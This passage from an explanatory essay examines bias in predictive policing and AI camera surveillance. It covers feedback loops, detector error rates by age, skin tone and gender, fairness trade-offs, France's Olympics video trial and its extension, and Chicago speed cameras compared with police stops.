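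The algorithm would have sent extra patrols to Black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups' estimated rates of drug use were about equal. Lum and Isaac then assumed that officers would discover 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those crimes to the records. With these records, the algorithm assigned an increasingly high risk of crime to the places it had already chosen.

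PredPol replied, in Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, that it did not forecast drug crimes because police can enforce drug laws selectively. This is a fair objection to using the Oakland figures to describe PredPol's product, but in making it the company also conceded that the choice of records matters. The company's founders later found, using Los Angeles data, that arrest rates for people of colour were about the same whether the software or human analysts chose the hot spots, according to The Markup (2021). The software may therefore have been no worse than the analysts, but the analysts may have worked from the same records.

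Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, worked out why the loop occurs. In their model, an officer chooses between two areas each day by drawing a ball from an urn. Balls labelled A send the officer to area A, and balls labelled B to area B. The ball goes back, and if the officer discovers a crime, another ball with the same label goes in too. With $n_A$ and $n_B$ balls in the urn and true crime rates $\lambda_A$ and $\lambda_B$, the chance that the next new ball is an A is

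$$\frac{n_A\lambda_A}{n_A\lambda_A + n_B\lambda_B}$$

The counts $n_A$ and $n_B$ should not be there, but they enter because the officer can discover crime only in the area visited. If the true crime rates are 10% and 11%, the officer eventually goes to the second area practically every day. If the rates are equal, the long-run split depends on the urn's starting balls and on luck, so the officer never learns that they are equal.

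Residents' reports weaken the loop because they come from both areas wherever the officer goes. If reports and the officer's discoveries count equally and both reflect the true rates, then under Ensign and colleagues' equations the officer goes to the 11% area on about 53.6% of days, close to the correct 52.4%. The loop disappears if only residents' reports count, but residents may report some groups more readily than others.

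The researchers also found a way to correct the forecasts without changing the forecasting software. The department randomly discards 90% of the incidents that officers discover in an area they visit 90% of the time, and 10% of those in an area they visit 10% of the time. In simulations of the two areas of Oakland with the most recorded drug crime, the uncorrected model ended up sending every patrol to one of them. The corrected model settled near sending 56.7% of patrols there, which matched that area's true share of the crime in the two areas. The correction works only if officers who visit an area discover crime there at its true rate. If they stop one group more readily for the same conduct, discarding records at random doesn't remove the bias.

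### When camera alerts create the same loop

Unlike a patrol, a fixed camera watches the same corner all day, regardless of what has been recorded there. But cameras create a feedback loop when people use the alerts to decide where to look next. Suppose two streets each have 100 fights a year that nobody reports, and only the first has a camera. A detector that catches 80% of fights would add 80 to the records for the first street and none for the second. A department that placed its next camera where the most fights were recorded would choose the first street again.

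Retraining the detector on operators' responses to its alerts can create another feedback loop, but it can also correct mistakes. In the invented example of 10,000 clips, the detector sent 80 correct alerts and 198 false ones. If operators marked all 278 correctly, the vendor could use the 198 examples of things that are not fights, including any bear hugs, to reduce false alarms. If operators were more likely to mark false alerts as real fights when they involved one group, the same retraining would build that bias into the detector.

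This loop doesn't arise if the cameras stay in the same places and the vendor never trains on the alerts. It also doesn't arise for a plate reader whose list contains only cars that their owners have reported stolen, because those reports don't depend on where the software found cars before.

Even careful operators who review only alerts never see the 20 fights the detector missed. A department could correct for this by also reviewing a random sample of the clips that raised no alert. If operators checked one in ten of those 9,722 clips, they would expect to find about two of the missed fights, and each would count as ten in an estimate of the total. Two fights are too few to compare groups, so the department would have to pool results from many cameras.

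## Different error rates for different groups

A person detector reports only "person" and a weapon detector only "weapon", but either can make more mistakes about one group than another. A distant child covers few pixels, and someone in a dark coat at night may barely stand out from the wall, so their scores may fall below a threshold that most adults pass easily in daylight. Some groups' scores fall below the threshold more often, even though it is the same for everyone. Poor training data can cause such gaps, as can body size, lighting, clothing and anything that hides part of the body.

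### A missed person and a false alarm

Researchers who test detectors usually report the miss rate, the share of real people, faces or weapons that the software fails to find (100% minus the true positive rate). People who worry about being stopped by the police care more about the false positive rate. A detector can be worse for a group on either measure or both.

The two mistakes do different harm. If the camera outside the bar misses a beating, nobody sends help. If it reports a fight that isn't happening, officers may question two friends who were only hugging. If the false alert is for a weapon, the officers may arrive with guns drawn.

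A group may have a low false positive rate because the software often fails to detect its members. The software can't raise a false alarm about a person it never detects, but it may also do little to protect that person.

### Faces

The face detector that Moussi and colleagues trained found Black faces less often than other faces, even when its training images included them. When the training images left out Asian or Indian faces, it found about 86% of the Black faces in the test images and between 89% and 92% of the faces in every other group. When they left out Black faces, it found 83.5% of the Black faces, so including them helped by only two or three percentage points. White people made up about 71% of the dataset, but the detector found their faces slightly less often than Asian and Indian ones. A group's share of the training data therefore explains little of the differences between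 groups.

The team gave each group test images of similar difficulty, so extra blur should not explain the gap. But a single annotator judged everyone's ethnicity, and the dataset leaves out the blurriest, smallest and most hidden faces, which are common on street cameras. An older study, *Robustness Disparities in Commercial Face Detection* (2021), used deliberately degraded pictures and found an error of 9.7% for darker-skinned people and 8.5% for lighter-skinned people. Dim light raised the error for both groups.

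Software can make more errors for one group because of a trait that the group label doesn't record. For *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025) tested software on 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas, who had consented and described themselves. Face detectors were less accurate for people who use the pronoun "he". For one detector, RetinaFace, baldness was a significant reason. A developer who looked only at gender might add more pictures of men, when the detector needed more pictures of bald people.

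These results matter for police software that blurs, searches or matches faces. A fight detector may not detect faces, so how well it detects whole bodies is more relevant.

### Whole people

Most tests of person detection come from research on self-driving cars. In *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019) labelled the skin tone of pedestrians in American driving footage. The detectors' average precision, a measure that counts both misses and false detections, was 4 to 10 percentage points lower for darker-skinned people. The main test set contained only 100 darker-skinned people, and the researchers calculated that confirming a 5-point gap would take about 4,000 darker-skinned and 12,000 lighter-skinned people. They did see the same pattern in their larger training set.

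In *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023), Li, Chen and colleagues tested eight detectors on four sets of street images. Their skin-tone figures come from the same collection of driving footage that Wilson and colleagues used. The table gives the share of each group that each detector missed.

| Detector | Adults | Children | Lighter skin | Darker skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade R-CNN | 5.1% | 26.6% | 5.2% | 3.0% |
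| Faster R-CNN | 5.2% | 26.1% | 5.9% | 3.3% |
| YOLOX | 12.6% | 42.5% | 5.2% | 3.8% |
| RetinaNet | 14.4% | 44.3% | 8.3% | 4.4% |
| MGAN | 33.6% | 46.5% | 52.9% | 54.9% |
| ALFNet | 36.6% | 53.5% | 42.6% | 44.0% |
| CSP | 37.7% | 50.4% | 61.4% | 64.8% |
| PRNet | 44.7% | 61.3% | 59.7% | 59.4% |
| Average | 23.8% | 43.9% | 30.2% | 29.7% |

The skin-tone gap that Wilson and colleagues found does not appear in this study. On average, the detectors missed both groups about equally often, and three of them (Cascade R-CNN, Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet) missed lighter-skinned people significantly more often. The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because Wilson and colleagues measured average precision, which takes false detections into account, while this study measured miss rates.

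Xiang and colleagues also found conflicting results. Person detectors were more accurate for darker skin on their own photographs, but more accurate for lighter skin on an older collection called FACET. Among photographs showing most of the body, Faster R-CNN's accuracy did not differ significantly by skin tone. For that detector, having part of the body hidden probably affects accuracy more than skin tone does. But if one group more often walks through crowds or behind parked cars, software analysing street camera video will still miss its members more often, whatever their skin colour.

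The evidence on age is much more consistent. Brandão (2019), in *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms*, found that all 24 detectors he tested missed children more often than adults. In Li and colleagues' study, all eight detectors also missed children more often, by an average of 20 percentage points. Li and colleagues think size is the likely cause, because children cover fewer pixels and the detectors missed small figures more often in general. Researchers can check whether size explains a gap by comparing people who are equally tall in the picture, as *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) does for differences related to posture and hidden joints.

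Darkness also affected the detection of men and women differently. By day the detectors missed about 17% of each, but at night they missed 36.6% of women and 33.2% of men. Six of the eight detectors had a significant gap at night. Li and colleagues' images came from cameras mounted on cars, so the exact figures won't apply to a camera on a pole, but those cameras also have to detect small children and work in the dark.

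A gap in detecting people can grow at later stages of the analysis. Faster R-CNN found about 95% of adults and 74% of children. If a fight detector has to find both people before it can score a fight, and the misses are independent, it would find both people in 90% of adult pairs but only 55% of pairs of children. Having many frames of video in which to find them would narrow the difference, unless the children stay small or half hidden throughout.

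### Poses and weapons

Xiang and colleagues also tested pose estimation. Across their eight tasks, people over 50, people with darker skin and people of African ancestry appeared more often among the groups with the worst results. People under 30, people with lighter skin and people of Asian ancestry appeared more often among those with the best. The pattern varied by model and task, so these combined results don't show how large the gap is for pose estimation alone.

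The dataset gives vendors of pose-based software a way to support their claims of neutrality. Its photographs are public and have 33 points marked on each body, so a vendor could run its own pose estimator on them and publish the errors for each group. The results would not cover children, because the dataset includes only adults, and they might understate the errors, because most of the people stand close to the camera.

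Evidence on weapons is scarcer. *EgoPolice* (Gonzalez Saez-Diez, Chung and colleagues, 2026) found that even the best models tested, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, had difficulty recognising the action "Weapon Out" in police body-camera footage. According to Princeton Engineering's *AI tools can miss the mark on police bodycam footage*, the test drew on 185 hours of video, and the most accurate of 12 models were right about 77% of the time on one-minute clips. The article gives no figures by group, and newer models may do better.

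Mustafa and Husain (2026), in *From Weapons to Events*, tested more recent models on 27 British body-camera recordings and list among their limitations that "group differences are unmeasured". Their annotations do not record anyone's perceived race, gender or age, so nobody could work out the differences from them. Neither these sources nor Actuate's account of its own tests provides a miss rate or a false positive rate for weapons by race, gender or age. Google Vision's mistake with the thermometer shows the danger of such errors but does not establish how often they happen.

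Researchers would need about 700 clips of real weapons for each group to distinguish a miss rate of 10% from one of 15% at the usual levels of statistical significance and power. Mustafa and Husain's dataset has eight recordings in which officers face somebody holding a knife, a hammer or something similar.

### What facial recognition tests add

Official laboratories have measured differences in error rates between groups most thoroughly in facial recognition. This is a different task, in which software compares a face with stored faces to identify someone, and a false positive is a match to the wrong person. The results are useful here mainly as evidence of how much error rates can vary.

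In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reported on 189 algorithms. False positive rates often differed between demographic groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates usually differed by a factor of less than three. But NIST did not find large differences in every algorithm.

Differences in error rates between groups depend on the match threshold as well as the algorithm, so a good result for one product may not hold for another, or for the same product at a different threshold. In 2023 the UK's National Physical Laboratory tested the live facial recognition system used by the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police. It found no statistically significant difference between ethnic groups at the recommended threshold, but at lower thresholds the system wrongly matched Black people more often. The laboratory later tested the search tool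 for the Police National Database and published the results in December 2025. At one setting, the false positive rate was 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people.

### A year of walking past cameras

A small difference per camera pass can become a larger one over a year, especially if one group also passes more cameras. If $q$ is the chance of a false alert on each pass and $n$ is the number of passes, the chance of at least one false alert is

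$$1 - (1 - q)^n$$

Suppose a detector raises 1 false alert per 100,000 passes for one group and 2 per 100,000 for another. Each member of the first group passes a camera 2 times a day, or 730 times a year, and each member of the second passes one 6 times a day, or 2,190 times a year. The table shows the effect of the error rate separately from the effect of passing cameras more often.

| False alerts per 100,000 passes | 2 passes a day | 6 passes a day |
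|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7% | 2.2% |
| 2 | 1.4% | 4.3% |

The chance of at least one false alert in a year is about 0.7% for a member of the first group and 4.3% for a member of the second. The second figure is almost six times the first because the second group has twice the error rate and three times the exposure. Lowering its error rate to match the first group's would still leave a threefold difference.

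The calculation assumes that every pass carries the same independent risk, but the same person may set off the software repeatedly. Suppose all the false alerts in the second group were for the 1% of its members who walk with crutches. The group's average would still be 2 per 100,000 passes, but only about 1% of its members would have a false alert in a year, and they would average more than four each.

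Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, finds a much larger disparity in a different kind of system. The system checks many facts about each person, such as whether they were near various crime scenes, and flags anyone who matches at least a set number. In one example, two neighbourhoods of 100,000 innocent people each undergo 100 checks, and three matches trigger an alert. Each check has a 0.5% chance of matching a resident of the lightly watched neighbourhood and a 2% chance in the heavily watched one. Pollanen calculates that this fourfold difference in exposure produces about 23 times as many false alerts, with about 1,400 in the first neighbourhood and 32,300 in the second.

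The threshold on the number of matches causes the jump. With $\lambda$ expected chance matches per person, the chance of at least $m$ matches is approximately

$$1 - e^{-\lambda}\sum_{j=0}^{m-1}\frac{\lambda^j}{j!}$$

and when matches are rare, this grows roughly in proportion to $\lambda^m$. If a single match were enough for an alert, the same fourfold exposure would only about double the share of people flagged. If the system required five matches, false alerts would fall to about 17 in the first neighbourhood and 5,300 in the second. There would be far fewer in total, but the second neighbourhood would have about 300 times as many as the first.

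Pollanen assumes that everyone is innocent, that one person's matches don't affect another's, that each check has a small chance of a match, and that the same threshold applies to everybody. In the example, the checks on each person are also independent and equally likely to produce a match. An ordinary fight alert depends on one scene, so the camera example above fits it better than this model does. The model fits better when police combine sightings, as in Flock's ready-made search for vehicles that visited three or more shops in three days. If the cameras cover only one neighbourhood's shops, innocent drivers there are far more likely to appear in the results.

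### Why the measures cannot all be equal

A department might ask a vendor for equal precision, equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates across groups. If fights are more common in one group's footage than in another's, a detector that catches some fights and raises some false alarms cannot provide all three.

The reason is simple algebra. Let $p$ be the share of clips that show a fight, known as the base rate. Let $t$ be the true positive rate, $f$ the false positive rate and $v$ the precision. Correct alerts make up a share $pt$ of all clips and false alerts a share $(1-p)f$, so

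$$v = \frac{pt}{pt + (1-p)f}$$

Rearranging this gives

$$f = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-v}{v}\cdot t$$

If two groups have the same $v$ and the same $t$ but different $p$, they must have different $f$, unless precision is 100%. Chouldechova published this relationship in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), for scores that predict reoffending. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a related result in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). If a risk score has the same meaning for both groups, the groups' average scores must differ among positive cases, negative cases or both, unless the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect.

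The invented fight detector reviews 10,000 clips from each group. Group A's clips contain 100 fights and group B's contain 200, and the detector catches 80% of the fights in both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alerts | 80 | 160 |
| **With equal false positive rates** | | |
| False alerts | 198 | 196 |
| False positive rate | 2% | 2% |
| Precision | 29% | 45% |
| **With equal precision** | | |
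| False alerts | 198 | 396 |
| False positive rate | 2% | 4% |
| Precision | 29% | 29% |

If false positive rates are equal, an alert about group A is more likely to be wrong than one about group B. Equalising precision instead makes an innocent scene involving group B twice as likely to cause an alert as one involving group A. An officer deciding whether to believe an alert may care more about precision, while a resident who has done nothing may care more about the false positive rate, and the department cannot use mathematics to decide which of them to favour.

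A vendor can therefore fairly cite the theorem when someone demands equality on every measure at once, but it is a poor answer to most of the other complaints in this section. Base rates don't explain why a detector misses more children than adults, because a miss rate is calculated only from people who are actually present. The theorem also doesn't excuse a detector that mistakes hugs for fights. If both groups fight equally often, all three measures can be equal, so a gap in false alerts needs another explanation.

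Under the formula, different base rates can explain only a limited gap in false positive rates. In the example, a doubled base rate accounts for about twice the false positive rate at equal precision. If group B's false positive rate were ten times group A's and the detector caught the same share of fights in both, alerts about group B would be much less reliable, and the vendor could not attribute the whole gap to base rates.

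A vendor who relies on this argument also needs to know the true base rates. Police records may not supply them, as the Oakland drug arrests showed. A department that uses such records to defend a higher false positive rate may be using past enforcement to justify more enforcement.

### Whether better models close the gaps

Defenders of the technology can argue that these problems will fade as detectors improve, and the formula partly supports this. If the fight detector's precision rose to 95% for both groups and the detector still caught 80% of fights, the false positive rates would be about 0.04% for Group A and 0.09% for Group B. Group B's rate would still be twice as high, but very few innocent people in either group would face a false alert.

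However, detectors do not necessarily improve equally for everyone. In Li and colleagues' results, the four detectors that missed the fewest adults had larger gaps between children and adults than the other four. Cascade R-CNN missed children about five times as often as adults. PRNet, the least accurate detector overall, missed children only 1.4 times as often, mainly because it missed so many adults too. Better lighting helped more with these gaps. By day, the detectors missed fewer people than at night, the gap between men and women almost vanished, and the gap between children and adults narrowed slightly.

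A high average accuracy can also hide much lower accuracy for some groups. Aslam, Alsayed and colleagues (2026), in *CIFA*, tested software that classifies gender from photographs of faces, and measured its accuracy for combinations of race, age and conditions such as poor light, low image quality or glasses. Accuracy for the worst combination was as much as 26 percentage points below overall accuracy. Several standard remedies, including giving neglected groups more weight in training, reduced some of these gaps, but none worked consistently across datasets and models. Classifying gender is a different task from finding a person or a weapon, and when many small groups are compared, the lowest score is partly due to chance. Still, a vendor that reports only one figure for each race could miss a high error rate for, say, older Black women at night.

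A detector with a small gap between groups can still perform badly. Of the eight detectors, CSP had the smallest gap between children and adults, at about 13 percentage points, but it missed half of the children. Cascade R-CNN had a gap of 21 points and missed about a quarter of them. A city that wanted to protect children would do better with Cascade R-CNN, despite its larger gap.

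## The choice of which behaviours to detect

Even a detector that made no mistakes would find only the events on its list, which people write before any model runs. The vendor decides which detectors to build, and the police force, transport company or council decides which of them to switch on. These decisions can largely determine whom the alerts are about, even if nobody mentions race, gender or age. With an anomaly detector, which flags departures from footage of ordinary life, whoever picks that footage makes the choice instead.

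Kayser-Bril found European police using systems said to detect behaviours ranging from driving in bus lanes to theft, assault and the formation of aggressive groups. A bus lane's edges are painted on the road, but there is no such clear line between an aggressive group and a loud one.

| Target | What software can measure | What a person has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Fire | Flames, smoke | Very little |
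| Driving the wrong way | Direction of movement | Which direction is right |
| Entering a closed area | Position relative to a line | Where the line goes, and who may cross it |
| Abandoned bag | An object with nobody near it | How near, and for how long |
| Overcrowding | People per square metre | How many are too many |
| Loitering | Time spent in one place | Whether the person has a good reason to be there |
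| Aggression | Speed, gestures, distance between people | Whether the contact is hostile |
| Suspicious behaviour | Nothing in particular | Nearly everything |

Defining a target physically limits the harm that a mistake can do. If software mistakes a fountain at sunset for a fire, an operator loses a minute, whereas a family whose noisy argument is mistaken for aggression may have to explain itself to a police officer. Physically defined targets can still be hard to detect. In the French trial described below, fire was among the events that software handled worst.

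### A perfect detector of lingering

Suppose a police department wants to catch drug dealers in a square. Its software can't recognise a drug deal, so the department has it flag anyone who stays in one spot for more than ten minutes. Two groups of 1,000 people use the square. Each group includes five dealers, all of whom linger. In total, 50 people linger in group A and 150 in group B, perhaps because more people in group B live in small flats without gardens and meet their friends outside.

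The software has no information about groups and detects lingering perfectly.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who linger | 50 | 150 |
| Dealers among them | 5 | 5 |
| Innocent people flagged | 45 of 995 (4.5%) | 145 of 995 (14.6%) |
| Share of alerts that are about a dealer | 10% | 3.3% |

An innocent member of group B is more than three times as likely to cause an alert, and each alert about group B is less likely to lead to a dealer. If $N$ is the size of a group, $n$ the number who linger and $k$ the number of dealers, the share of innocent people flagged is

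$$\frac{n-k}{N-k}$$

and precision, counted against dealing, is $k/n$. Only $n$ differs between the groups. Better training can't narrow the gap, because the detector has made no errors about lingering. Different rates of offending don't explain it either, since both groups have five dealers.

A vendor testing this product would compare its alerts with clips marked "lingering" and correctly report 100% precision for both groups. The problem would appear only if somebody checked the alerts against the crime the department cared about.

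Detecting a different behaviour could help more than improving the model. Suppose 20 people in each group, including all the dealers, hand something to a stranger. An alert that detected this perfectly would flag 15 innocent people in each group, about 1.5%, and one alert in four would be about a dealer. Software may be unable to spot such a small gesture from a camera on a pole, though. Raising the time limit might be easier. If most of group B's lingerers leave after half an hour and the dealers stay all evening, a two-hour limit would remove most of the false suspicion. The department would need to watch the square and count how many people stay that long to find out.

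### France's closed list

France set out its list in regulations. A law of 19 May 2023, passed for the Paris Olympics, allowed the software on a trial basis until 31 March 2025. Its only permitted purpose was the safety of sporting, recreational and cultural events that faced a particular risk of terrorism or serious harm to people. The trial could cover the venues, their surroundings and the public transport serving them. The Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025), the official assessment of the trial, gives the eight events that a government decree then allowed the software to report:

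- an abandoned object
- the presence or use of a weapon
- a person or vehicle going against the normal direction of travel
- a person or vehicle in a forbidden or sensitive area
- a person on the ground after a fall
- a crowd movement
- too many people in one place
- a fire starting

The list drew on a risk analysis for the Games, to which 25 public and private bodies contributed. The analysis ranked lone gunmen, suspect packages, intrusions and dangerous crowding among the most critical risks. It is a better starting point than past arrests, which partly reflect where police have looked.

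The law banned face recognition, all other biometric processing and any link to other files of personal data. According to the committee, the detection software didn't use gait, emotion or the colour of clothing. An alert could identify only the event, and couldn't by itself justify a prosecution or a decision about an individual. The state also chose software that doesn't keep learning while in use, so operators' reactions couldn't automatically alter the models.

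All this makes the trial a demanding version of the attribute-free approach, with strict limits on the targets as well as on the output.

### What the software reported

Most of the results concern software from one company, Wintics. RATP, which runs the Paris metro, counted the following alerts during the Olympics.

| Event | Alerts | Technically correct | Operationally relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
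| Person in a forbidden area | 1,546 | 1,222 (79%) | 11 |
| Too many people | 346 | 305 (88%) | 1 |
| Abandoned object | 193 | 42 (22%) | 2 |

The last two columns reflect the Comité d'évaluation's distinction between two kinds of false positive. In a technical false positive, the software is wrong about what is on screen. In an operational one, it correctly reports a listed event that is of no interest, such as an authorised maintenance worker on the tracks. The 45 and 145 innocent lingerers in the invented square are operational false positives. Three quarters of RATP's 2,085 alerts were technically correct, but only 14 were of interest. The committee attributes the low number partly to the exceptional number of police and staff on site, who could deal with trouble without an alert, so the share might be higher in an ordinary week.

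Railway stations had a similar problem with luggage. SNCF, the national rail company, received 270 alerts for abandoned objects during the Games. Of these, 168 were technically wrong, mostly because the software had flagged station furniture, reflections or puddles. Another 81 were technically correct but were triggered by cleaning equipment. SNCF considered the remaining 21 relevant.

The Paris police had better results with movement. During the Paralympics they recorded 21 alerts for going the wrong way, all correct, and 401 for crowding, of which 42 were wrong. Three of the seven fire alerts were false. Across the whole trial, the fire detectors reacted to car headlights, flashing lights, illuminated signs and fountains at sunrise or sunset. The software couldn't reliably distinguish someone who had fallen from someone lying down by choice, and in Paris it confused people with objects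 of similar size. The police there gave up on fall detection before the operational phase.

Only Cannes tested weapon detection, with software from another company, Videtics. At the film festival, the detector raised alarms for outstretched arms and for people scratching their noses, but missed some guns that police officers wore close to the body. Results improved by the Christmas market, after the city used lower cameras and better settings, though bag straps and pushchairs still caused false alarms. Officers went to check one weapon alert in Cannes and found a blunt katana that someone had won at a fairground stall. If pushchairs often trigger alerts, parents of small children will face more false alerts than other people, even though the software isn't designed to detect parents. The committee gives no figures for how often pushchairs caused false alarms.

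The most troubling error concerned abandoned objects. The software sometimes mistook people who were sitting or standing still for luggage, and the committee mentions homeless people in particular. The software was meant to detect objects that stay in one place without an owner, but it can confuse a man asleep against a wall beside his bags with such an object. Neither leaving race, gender and age out of the alert nor banning biometrics prevented this.

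### Whether the French list prevented discrimination

The Comité d'évaluation found no case of discriminatory use of the software, but accepted that it could happen. An operator could draw the detection zone over a single stand in a stadium to watch younger or poorer fans, or choose metro stations because of who uses them. In the trial, RATP picked stations near large gatherings or where many lines meet, and the events attracted varied crowds.

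France's Defender of Rights, an independent ombudswoman, also warned the committee that software might class equipment a disabled person needs as an unauthorised object, and that officials might use the software to find groups of people standing about in working-class districts. She thought a short list of permitted events made discrimination less likely. The list rules out searching for such groups, at least on paper, because standing about is not one of the eight events.

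These findings are fairly good evidence about where the cameras were and whether anyone misused them, but weak evidence about whether the software made more errors for some groups than for others. The committee's discussion of discrimination contains no error rates by race, gender, age or disability, and operators only occasionally checked for events the software had missed.

Two operators could work from the same legal list and still watch for rather different things, because the decree left them to draw the zones and set the thresholds. They often did so to keep the number of alerts manageable. Some counted a crowd as too dense only if it had more than ten people and more than five per square metre. RATP set the speed threshold for crowd movements so high that it received no such alerts during the Olympics.

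Some users wanted a longer list. RATP suggested adding fights and the non-biometric tracking of individuals, and one of its agents wanted help spotting unlicensed street vendors. Some Paris police operators thought the software might be more useful for everyday policing, or for noticing when a demonstration suddenly changes direction. Although the list is closed, the government can still add such uses to it.

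### From the Olympics to 2030

France designed the trial for the 2024 Games but has continued it since. In April 2025 the Constitutional Council rejected an early attempt to extend it because the extension was unrelated to the transport bill that contained it, according to La Quadrature du Net (2025), a digital-rights association that opposes the technology. Parliament then extended the trial to the end of 2027 in a law for the 2030 Winter Olympics. During the debate on the Olympics bill, a speaker in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house, said there had been too little time before the 2024 Games for two matters, one of which was the video trial.

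A further extension was more contested. In June 2026 a lower-house committee removed it from a public-order bill known as RIPOST by adopting a Socialist proposal, Vicot, Saulignac and colleagues' (2026) *Amendement N°CL318*. In an amendment published by the Assemblée nationale, the government proposed restoring the extension until 31 December 2030. In a counter-proposal, Green deputies Amirshahi, Arrighi and colleagues sought to keep the 2027 date, arguing that no evaluation had convincingly shown that the software was effective. The government's date prevailed. The Constitutional Council upheld most of the law on 14 August, according to RTL's *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance"* (2026).

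La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) reports that the software may now cover not only one-off events but also the surroundings of buildings and public places that are especially exposed to terrorism or serious violence, whether permanently or because of exceptional circumstances. A permit can last three months instead of one, and officials can renew it for as long as the threat continues. A ministerial order will name the buildings, but the minister had not yet published it in September 2026. The association calls the successive extensions a strategy of small steps and fears near-permanent surveillance in any French city. It notes that officials have already found a sufficient risk at Taylor Swift concerts and football matches.

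La Quadrature du Net reports no new kinds of event that the software is allowed to detect. But the wider choice of places weakens the committee's reassurance about discrimination, which rested largely on the variety of events and sites. A camera outside a fixed building films the same residents, commuters and rough sleepers every day, whereas a concert draws a different audience each night. The minister's choice of buildings will therefore determine who is repeatedly exposed to false alerts.

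### Behaviours, not people

British councils have bought cameras with much vaguer targets. Liberty Investigates' *Councils are using facial recognition technology in CCTV cameras* (2026) found face recognition switched on in 130 cameras in Preston and 193 in North Tyneside, so these systems can identify people as well as monitor their behaviour. Sellers advertise such cameras as able to detect weapons, trespass and "aggressive behaviour", and each user chooses which functions to activate. Preston's council says the technology helps it deter and detect anti-social behaviour, violence and aggression. A North Tyneside document lists tracking "suspicious persons and activity" among the uses.

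Neither council consulted the public first. Many of North Tyneside's cameras are in housing blocks, where the choice of which behaviours to detect matters more. Someone in a railway tunnel is usually trespassing, but a teenager on the stairs of a housing block may live there. If a council set its cameras to report lingering or noisy groups, the alerts would mainly affect people with nowhere else nearby to meet. This is a risk rather than a finding, because Liberty Investigates doesn't report which behaviour alerts, if any, the two councils have activated.

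Transport companies have a stronger reason to use such software, because someone on the tracks is in danger whatever their intentions. The Comité d'évaluation notes that London Underground analysed live video with AI in a trial at Willesden Green station between October 2022 and September 2023. New York's transit agency has said that the technology it is considering would identify behaviours, not people. That promise addresses privacy but not equal treatment, since the lingering detector in the invented square also identified a behaviour and no people.

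### Whether legislatures have already made the choice

Defenders can reply that elected legislatures, rather than vendors or the police, mostly choose the targets, because legislatures decide which conduct is an offence and software that reports offences applies their decision. On this view, anyone who objects that a good assault detector sends more alerts about men should object to the law against assault instead. This is a strong defence of alerts for violence, trespass and driving the wrong way, and an even stronger one for speeding, where the law sets an exact limit.

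But the law forbids far more than any camera network looks for, and many offences never happen in front of a camera. A street camera can film someone selling sunglasses from a blanket, but not an employer underpaying staff. In *The Ambivalence of Surveillance*, a critical essay on French policing, Saxby writes that the interior minister's "zero delinquency" plan treated visible offenders, such as drug dealers, street vendors and petty thieves, as the worst. If most of a city's unlicensed vendors came from one immigrant community, the detector that the RATP agent wanted would send most of its alerts about that community, even if it never made a mistake. The legislature made street vending illegal, but someone else would have chosen to watch for it ahead of other offences.

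Software also has difficulty with offences that depend on intention. A French bill on shop cameras, as adopted by the Assemblée nationale, covers events that may "present or reveal" a risk of theft. A shopper who drops a tin into her own bag may be stealing it, or she may find a basket hard to carry with a walking stick and intend to pay at the till. The gesture is the same in both cases, so the software will flag honest shoppers as well as thieves, and shoppers who need a free hand will trigger more of these alerts than others. Parliament left a similar proposal for shops out of the RIPOST law, according to La Quadrature du Net, although many shops already use such software.

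Alerts for lawful conduct are not always objectionable. Falling over and standing in a dense crowd are legal, but both belong on a list meant to prevent injuries, and someone who collapses on a platform will probably be glad that a camera detected it. The defence based on legislation fails when police use lawful conduct as a sign of guilt. No law forbids sitting in the invented square for eleven minutes, so police can't justify alerts about the 145 innocent members of group B by saying they should have obeyed the law.

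A department could still defend the lingering alert by arguing that it only prompts an operator to look, who may look at anyone in a public square. That defence is reasonable if the operator closes the alert after seeing nothing wrong, but poor if officers then question everyone flagged. If they do, the department should be able to show that lingering predicts dealing well enough to justify the stops, and about equally well for each group. In the example, it would have to defend a 10% chance of finding a dealer in one group and a 3.3% chance in the other.

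The weight of the legislature's approval also depends on how much it approved. The French parliament set the purpose and limits, the government chose the eight events, and operators set the thresholds. Many American police departments write their own rules for the whole system. A council that wants aggression alerts in a housing block could at least show residents clips of what it counts as aggression and let them object before it turns the alerts on.

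## How cameras compare with police officers in practice

One way to judge whether camera alerts are a neutral baseline for policing is to compare them with police officers, who can often see a person's race before deciding what to do. The best field evidence comes from traffic enforcement in Chicago, which has a large network of speed cameras and detailed records of whom its officers stop.

### Speed cameras and police stops in Chicago

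Xu, Smart and colleagues (2024), in *Racial composition of road users, traffic citations, and police stops*, estimated the racial mix of drivers on each of the city's roads and compared it with about 650,000 police stops and more than 700,000 camera tickets from 2019. On roads where half of the drivers were Black, Black drivers received about 54% of the camera tickets but accounted for about 70% of the police stops. On roads where half were white, white drivers received just under half of the tickets but accounted for less than 20% of the stops.

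It helps to turn these shares into rates. If a group makes up a share $d$ of the drivers and receives a share $s$ of the tickets, its members get tickets at

$$R = \frac{s/(1-s)}{d/(1-d)}$$

times the rate of everyone else. With $d$ at 50%, the camera figure gives 1.2 and the police figure gives 2.3. A Black driver was therefore about 1.2 times as likely as another driver on the same road to get a camera ticket, but 2.3 times as likely to face a police stop. This is strong evidence for the defenders of cameras, because it compares the two kinds of enforcement in one city and takes account of who was on the road.

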